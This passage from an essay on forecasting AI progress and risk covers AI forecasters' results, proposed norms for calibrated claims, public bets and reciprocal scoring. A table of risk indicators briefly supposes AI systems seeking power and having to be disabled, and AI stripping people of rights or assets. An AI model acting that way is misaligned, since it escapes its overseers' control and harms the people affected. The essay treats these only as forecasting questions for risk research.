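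Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 researcher survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, across different wordings, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who is far more pessimistic than most of them, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). That is over a hundred times the median superforecaster's figure, and no result in these records is evidence against either estimate.

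### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 AI systems had become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a ranking based on questions generated from data such as share prices and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Superforecasters, the most bullish group on this subject, had expected AI to beat them only by 2028, according to an institute summary that Good Judgment quotes.

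*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the claim. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, and the superforecasters had made them mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time and plans a new round. Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy the markets, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) supports that suspicion, finding that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so parity on these questions may mean only that both stayed near the price.

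In a more recent comparison, Metaculus matches ten of its best human forecasters ("pros") against the ten best AI systems ("bots"), which can't see the pros' answers. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the pros gave it. The last column shows what the average score means in a typical case.

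| Season | Bots' average score against the pros | If the pros gave 50% to what happened, the bots gave about |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The spring gap reported in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* was too small to be statistically significant, as was the summer gap. Humans still took the four highest individual places in the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). AI and human forecasters seem roughly equal, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

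An AI system has no earlier statement to defend and no investors to impress, so it lacks several of the motives that distort human forecasts. Researchers can ask it the same question every day, reword the question to see whether the answer changes, and keep every reply. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a system can do in half an hour research that would take a human forecaster a week, and mentions one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the firm that built that system, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints three systems' probabilities and reasons beside the forecasts of experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can see where they differ and why.

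These systems can add information even when a better forecaster is available. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system did worse than the market consensus on a set of hard questions, but averaging the two forecasts beat the consensus alone. An AI forecast of AI progress could also help by showing how far public figures' forecasts differ from an estimate made without their motives.

The people who build AI forecasters have reputations and prizes to think about. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, found that 38% of the winning bots in its autumn 2025 contest had limits on how high or low their probabilities could go, probably because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. These limits partly correct overconfidence, but they are also a kind of hedging by the developer. Google DeepMind and xAI have also entered systems in ForecastBench, and their parent companies' prospects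 depend on AI progress. Readers would want evidence that a company's model applies the same standard to that company's forecasts as to its rivals'.

Using many AI systems doesn't produce many independent forecasts, either. In the spring contest, the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey had all used recent versions of the same OpenAI model. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the pros than the best ten did.

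The spring 2026 Metaculus questions had answers by May, and none of the contests has scored an AI forecast about 2040. An AI system that gave a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would not have Irving's personal stake in the argument, but it would have no better record on such questions than Irving has.

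## Norms that would reward calibrated claims about AI

Asking forecasters to be more honest will achieve little while vague wording and early dates still bring rewards. The norms below are meant to change which claims are rewarded. Nobody has tried them together, and the evidence for them comes mostly from other fields and from the few AI forecasters who already follow one or two of them.

| Norm | Incentive it changes | Who bears the cost | How someone could game it |
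|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters state the event, date, probability and resolution rule | A vague claim costs nothing when it misses | Forecasters, who become easier to catch out | Pick a narrow event and keep the broad claim vague |
| They print the mode and median together | The most dramatic year gets the attention | Forecasters, who lose a striking title | Put the median in a footnote |
| They say beforehand what would count as a miss | Reinterpreting a failure is free | Forecasters | Describe a miss so extreme that it can't happen |
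| They update on a schedule | Forecasters can rush out welcome corrections and delay awkward ones | Forecasters, in staff time | Add extra updates when the news helps |
| They score all their past claims | People advertise their hits | Anyone with a long public record | Pad the list with easy claims |
| They keep the probability apart from the call to act | A bigger number makes a stronger plea | Campaigners and lobbyists | Exaggerate the loss instead |
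| Reporters print the probability and the speaker's record | Boldness gets quoted whatever happened last time | Newsrooms, in time and space | Send reporters a flattering selection |
| Reporters compare like with like | A "delay" makes a story | Newsrooms, which lose some headlines | Offer whichever statistic moved most |
| Funders pay by absolute score over many questions | A single prize rewards exaggeration | Funders, who lose the publicity of a winner | Answer only easy questions |
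| Funders pay for independent resolvers | Forecasters grade themselves | Funders | Lobby the resolver over wording |
| Companies publish internal forecasts after a delay | Investors may hear one number and planners another | Companies | Write internal forecasts with later readers in mind |

### What forecasters would do

A claim with an event, a date, a probability and a resolution rule is useful only if readers know what the event is supposed to show. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad because they disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. When the result came in, a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* admitted losing track of the views behind the disagreement. A forecaster can prevent this by stating in a sentence which larger claim the event tests.

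Forecasts of change should also state their starting value. *AI 2027* was written on the assumption that AI was already speeding programmers up when the scenario came out. A METR study then suggested that AI was slowing some programmers down, and the AI Futures Project now thinks the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of the year. It tentatively argues that the scenario's grades are therefore too harsh. If the scenario had stated its starting value, graders could have told whether an error came from that value or from the predicted trend.

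Printing the mode and median together would have prevented much of the confusion of January 2026, though it makes for a duller title. The AI Futures Project has since published modal years, median dates and model outputs side by side. Forecasters who dislike statistics can show their uncertainty in a way that doesn't require readers to know what a median is. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks in each of five areas, including video, game design and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the other, harder one.

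A forecast is harder to reinterpret later if the forecaster says beforehand what would count as a miss. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judges three of the major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Forecasters could do the same for their own claims. Clear terms can also lead forecasters to admit error sooner. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett wrote in November 2022 that the bet was probably lost and conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded that December.

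The AI Futures Project has found it hard to keep to its own schedule. It announced quarterly updates in April 2026 but published the next one late, in mid-August, because it had been finishing another scenario. In that update, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecast dates had hardly changed. Forecasters should publish scheduled updates even when they have little new to report. The following update came out early because METR had published striking news. Extra updates are reasonable, but the scheduled ones should still appear, on dates fixed a year ahead.

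The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, is the best example of scoring every prediction. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next year's edition grades them all as originally worded. Of the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

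The writers grade themselves and warn readers to be suspicious of their partial verdicts. The warning is justified, because these made up about one in seven verdicts on the predictions from 2018 to 2024 and five of the ten on those from 2025. Counting each partial verdict as half right raises the 2025 score from 20% to 45%. The predictions also lack probabilities, so nobody can check the writers' calibration. Still, a reader who disagrees with a verdict can find the original sentence and the reason for the grade, which is more than most forecasters offer.

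Keeping the probability of disaster separate from the call to act is the hardest norm for people who believe disaster is close. Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence agencies to separate the two so that politicians with different priorities can trust the same number. Campaigners could publish the forecast on one page and the recommendation on another, with the probability below which they would drop the recommendation. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues instead put their new dates and their call for an industry-wide pause in the same opening summary. I don't think this shows that they raised the number to support the pause, but a sceptical minister might suspect it, and a stated threshold would help to address that suspicion.

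### What reporters would do

The experiments on uncertain advice found that readers accept probabilities, so the main obstacle is the work of checking forecasters' records. A reporter on a deadline can't reconstruct a chief executive's record from ten years of interviews. Volunteers have begun compiling such records for reporters. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* collected dated public claims about AI for later checking, including Amodei's about code, and a commenter suggested an account that people could tag to add a prediction to a database. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) attaches an archived source to each news item and links some items to the predictions they bear on.

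When a news story cites a forecaster's track record, the record should be for the same kind of claim as the forecast. Printing someone's record of predicting AI test scores a year ahead beside their forecast for 2040 may mislead readers more than leaving the record out.

A reporter can compare a forecaster's old and new dates for the same milestone and statistic in one sentence. In January 2026, for example, a newspaper could have written that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which would still have been a newsworthy delay. If a forecaster has changed the milestone or the statistic as well as the date, the reporter should ask them to restate the old forecast using the new one.

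### What funders and companies would do

As earlier examples showed, paying forecasters by their own scores avoids the exaggeration that a prize for the top score encourages. Funders who paid this way would no longer have an annual winner for newspapers to profile, but they could still publish long-run records if everyone answered the same questions.

Independent resolvers matter most where a company can decide whether its own forecast came true. They would also help on ordinary forecasting sites, where Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people constantly exploit the small print. A resolver could be a university department or an auditor, paid in advance for a fixed term so that it couldn't lose the contract over an unwelcome verdict. AI could do some of the work cheaply. *Hurtling through 2026* used Fable and Sol, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, for much of its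 scoring. But a model's developer may have an interest in the verdict, so a person should check the close calls.

The proposal about internal forecasts has the least evidence behind it. Publishing a company's planning forecasts two years later would let outsiders compare what planners expected with what the chief executive told investors. OpenAI already publishes some internal data on how its researchers use AI, and thinks the law should require companies to track their progress toward AI that improves itself. A company that expected to publish its forecasts might write flattering ones, or stop writing them down. Filing each forecast with an auditor on the day managers use it would discourage flattering forecasts, because the company would be planning with inaccurate numbers.

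### A company leader's claim

In autumn 2025 Sam Altman announced on a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). Altman called these goals that OpenAI might miss, but The Information described them as a very specific prediction by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

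OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, the company had reached its first goal, an automated research intern. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set, defined, measured and graded the goal itself. The definition also lacks a success rate. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that figure, but nobody can say whether it is good enough for an intern.

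The 2028 goal is still open, so OpenAI has time to restate it:

> OpenAI gives a __% chance that, by 31 March 2028, one of its systems will complete at least 15 of 20 AI research projects with no more than one human correction per project. Each project would take a skilled researcher about a month. Three researchers with no financial ties to OpenAI will choose the projects in secret and publish their verdicts by 30 June 2028.

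The numbers 15, 20 and one are only suggestions, and OpenAI may have good reasons to prefer others. The company should fill in the blank itself, because "We may totally fail" is as consistent with a 10% chance as with a 90% one. Keeping the chosen projects secret prevents the company from training a system on them.

### A warning rewritten

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027 already has a date and a condition. It needs a number, a visible event and a limit on what counts as a slowdown. Only a company can know whether it has reached their milestone, but an outsider could at least ask the staff:

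> Each of us gives a separate probability that, by 31 December 2027, more than half of the senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will say in a confidential survey that their company would make faster progress with its AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. An outside evaluator will run the survey. The forecast is void if companies or governments halt the training of the most advanced models for more than 90 days in total before then.

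The 90-day limit would settle in advance whether a short pause voids the forecast. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, for example, would have been too short to void it. Staff might give a false answer to protect their jobs or their company's share price, and a company might refuse to take part. The forecasters should say how they would resolve the forecast in those cases, perhaps by naming a second source of evidence.

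The group gave a joint range of 35–65% for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, a forecast of 65% will have a Brier score of 0.12 and a forecast of 35% will have 0.42, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed. Separate probabilities matter because a group that publishes only the range can point to the better end afterwards.

### A sceptic's claim

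The economist Bryan Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, a technology that takes decades to have its full effect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, expects it to change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan dismisses his own summary as "vague poetry" and gives the literal terms of their bet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if any of several dramatic changes, such as a quadrupling of inflation-adjusted world output, happens by the end of 2044.

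Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of about 7% a year, whereas 3% growth would make the economy about 1.8 times as large. The bet therefore separates the two views well, but it has two weaknesses. Caplan decides whether Karnofsky has won, and readers may have to wait until 2044. An earlier test could use the same growth rate:

> Caplan gives a __% chance that inflation-adjusted world output will rise or fall by less than 7% in every year from 2027 to 2035, according to the figures the International Monetary Fund has published by the end of 2037. A change of 7% or more in any year counts as a miss.

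This version doesn't depend on whether AI caused the change, which people could argue about for years. A war or a pandemic could therefore make Caplan lose, and his probability should allow for that. Caplan's side is also the safe one, since world output seldom moves that much. Karnofsky should publish a probability for the same event, because a correct forecast from Caplan would mean little if Karnofsky had also given the event 95%.

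### Early indicators of danger

These norms would not make a forecast of human extinction scoreable. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters can still name earlier events and say how much each would change their estimates.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions with resolution rules, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. A question was informative if it had a good chance of producing a large change, so an event that would transform someone's opinion but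 almost certainly won't happen scored low.

The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the researchers' were on average nine times as informative. The table shows some of the scores, as a percentage of the most information a question could provide.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
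| AI systems take away many people's rights or assets (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| AI developers must disable an AI that has been seeking power (by 2050) | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular platform questions | 0.28% |

Their rules are concrete. For instance, the second event would count if AI systems in some country prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. But eight forecasters are very few, and even the best question provides only a small part of the information that a perfect one would. The most informative event in the table is one that everybody wants to avoid, so waiting for it would be a poor safety policy. A sudden catastrophe might also happen before any of the indicators appeared.

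An indicator can also turn out to be uninformative because of how hard the test happens to be. Many people expected the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) to show how good AI had become. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had managed. The gold medal settled a bet but was weak evidence of progress. Forecasters do better when they use several indicators instead of one.

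The same method can show two sides what they disagree about. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that sceptics would mostly respond to demonstrations of harmful abilities, and worried participants to results in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The worried group also said that years of progress without certain dangerous abilities appearing would reassure them. This commits them to something, because today's estimate has to be the average of the possible later ones, as it does between scheduled updates. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, thinks an indicator has a 30% chance of appearing, and would then raise the risk to 34%. The estimate must fall to 14% if the indicator doesn't appear:

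0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%

A forecaster who puts the risk at 20%, and would raise it to 34% on bad news but leave it at 20% on good news, is either understating the risk they believe in or has not thought about the good news. Metaculus hosts a public version of the exercise, in which anyone can forecast extinction by 2100, four of the indicators, and the risk of extinction if each indicator does or does not appear. In 2030, readers can check whether people changed their forecasts as they said they would. Someone could game this by choosing indicators that will almost certainly never appear, so critics should help choose them.

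### Conditional forecasts and causes

Comparing the forecast chance of catastrophe if a law passes with the chance if it doesn't can mislead governments about whether the law would reduce the danger. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Mask mandates are most likely when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster may expect more deaths if there is a mandate than if there isn't, while still believing that masks save lives.

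The mistake can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law pausing AI development halves the risk of catastrophe and that politicians will pass it mainly after a serious incident.

| | An incident happens (20% chance) | No incident (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

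An accurate forecaster would put the risk at 3.6% if the law passes and 1.2% if it doesn't. The law seems to triple the risk because it usually passes after an incident, when the risk is higher, but it halves the risk whether or not there has been an incident.

One remedy is to ask a separate question about each combination of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which would soon tire a person, but Alexander points out that AI systems could work through them cheaply. AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his article. The institute is now trying causal questions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. It's unclear how well success in a game would carry over to AI policy.

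Karger and colleagues prefer to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else held equal, and to compare that with a forecast without the policy. This is the right question, but nobody can observe the answer, because the world will follow only one of the two paths. An ordinary conditional forecast can at least be scored if its condition is met.

### Bets

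A bet on the end of the world can work if the person who expects survival pays first, because the other person could not collect afterward. Caplan (2017) describes giving Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a similar deal with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date.

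These terms are weaker evidence of either man's beliefs than they appear to be. Doubling the money in under four years amounts to interest of more than 19% a year after inflation. If Colbourn could borrow from a bank at 8%, he would owe about $340 in 2030 instead of $500, and he wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended first, either. The loan is better for him than the bet whatever he believes, so he is probably paying the extra $160 to make a public statement. Caplan, who scoffs at extinction by AI, would profit on average even if he thought it fairly likely. If he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the bet would make sense for him at any chance of survival above about 61%.

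Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the years they think are left. It's a fair challenge, but banks lend against income and property, and someone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe has reason to stay solvent.

A bet can also end too early to test a forecast. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet, which runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom once it arrived was about 90%. His opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. If humanity survives past the deadline, Colbourn will lose, but AGI could still arrive within his five years. Every settled bet of this kind will also go against the person warning of extinction, because nobody would be left to settle it if extinction happened.

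Bets work better on events that people would survive. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks, to be judged by a panel they must both agree on. If AI can do eight of them by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to Brundage's charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to Marcus's. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure to expect a gain, while Marcus needs to see only about a 9% chance that AI falls short. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each has also promised to donate the same amount whoever wins, so the bet affects only the choice of charity. The judges have broad discretion, which helps them rule sensibly on tasks like "Oscar-caliber" writing but leaves room for dispute.

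A better practice is to publish the bettors' probabilities along with the bet. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) defined a "crash" by revenue thresholds for three companies, such as less than $400 million a year for Anthropic. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%. Readers will be able to score both probabilities, which they couldn't do from the stakes alone.

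### Predicting what others will say

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of an outcome that isn't available. The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully does best by researching it carefully too.

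Karger and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast the end-of-month values of ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group could win a bonus for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. The table shows the median error on a standardised scale.

| Group | Error in middle estimate | Error across the whole range |
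|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid to match the panel were about as accurate in their middle estimates as people paid for accuracy, and slightly worse when the researchers scored the full range of each forecast. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment did not quite test reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting superforecasters, whose prizes depended on what really happened. In forecasts of extinction, neither team's prizes could depend on a real outcome.

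In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American lives various pandemic policies would save. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think the recommendations hold up well in hindsight. These results are encouraging, though the forecasters were also paid for agreeing.

The method fails if forecasters can guess a common answer without doing the work. If everyone expects everyone else to type zero, each person does best by typing zero. Karger and colleagues show that one participant who is known to work hard can prevent this, provided that the others expect careful research to lead them all to the same answer. They also suggest hiding who is on which team, so that friends can't collude, and having outside judges rate the written reasoning. The method also gives a forecaster who has read something the other team hasn't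 seen a reason to ignore it. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same document, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

The most serious failure for AI is a mistake that both teams share. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. It solved one in September. Someone who believed 40% and expected the other team to say 5% would have scored best by saying 5%. Forecasters who also care about being right would land in between. If *a* is the weight they put on the truth and *r* the weight they put on the reward:

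stated probability = (*a* × own belief + *r* × expected median of the other team) / (*a* + *r*)

With equal weights, the person who believed 40% would report 22.5%. So although reciprocal scoring can make careful people work harder on a question that will never resolve, it rewards them for moving their forecasts toward the consensus when they know something others don't.

Organisers can reduce this damage by asking forecasters for both their own belief and a prediction of the other group's, and paying only for the prediction. If worried experts and sceptical superforecasters each predicted the other group's median, the scores would usefully show who understands the opposing case, though not who is right about extinction.

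### Objections to the norms

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, so people who warn about AI risk can give two probabilities, one that assumes current policy continues and one that allows for how they expect governments to respond. If governments act, only the second forecast can be scored. Company leaders should also forecast things they don't control, such as the share of code that AI writes at other firms. Readers should treat a score for a company's own targets as a measure of whether it delivers, not of how well its leaders forecast.

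Some forecasts are too dangerous to publish in full. A precise forecast of when AI will be able to help make a particular pathogen might help someone who wants to misuse it. The forecaster can lodge the full text with an independent body and publish only the date on which it will be opened, or a general version that omits the method. Because someone could lodge ten forecasts that predict different dates and later open only the right one, the body should publish how many forecasts each person has lodged and eventually grade them all. A few may have to stay secret permanently, and forecasters should get no public credit for those.

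**People will choose easy questions.** A forecaster who averages a Brier score of 0.25 on ten hard questions can improve the average to about 0.025 by adding ninety trivial ones. The State of AI Report recognises the temptation, since predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". Someone other than the forecaster should choose the questions, and the published score should measure improvement over a simple baseline, as the Weather Bureau's did for dry and rainy stations. The ninety trivial answers then add almost nothing, because the baseline gets them right too. A baseline for new kinds of events is partly guesswork, so comparing forecasters on identical questions is safer.

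**Exact numbers make forecasters appear to know more than anyone does.** Rounding partly solves this. A person who says 40% isn't claiming to have ruled out 45%, and multiples of ten are probably precise enough for distant questions. Rounding doesn't help with extinction, where 0.1% and 1% may lead to different policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable estimates still stands. The forecaster should label the number as a personal belief, give the reasons and indicators alongside it, and say whether they would still recommend the same policy if the number were ten times smaller.
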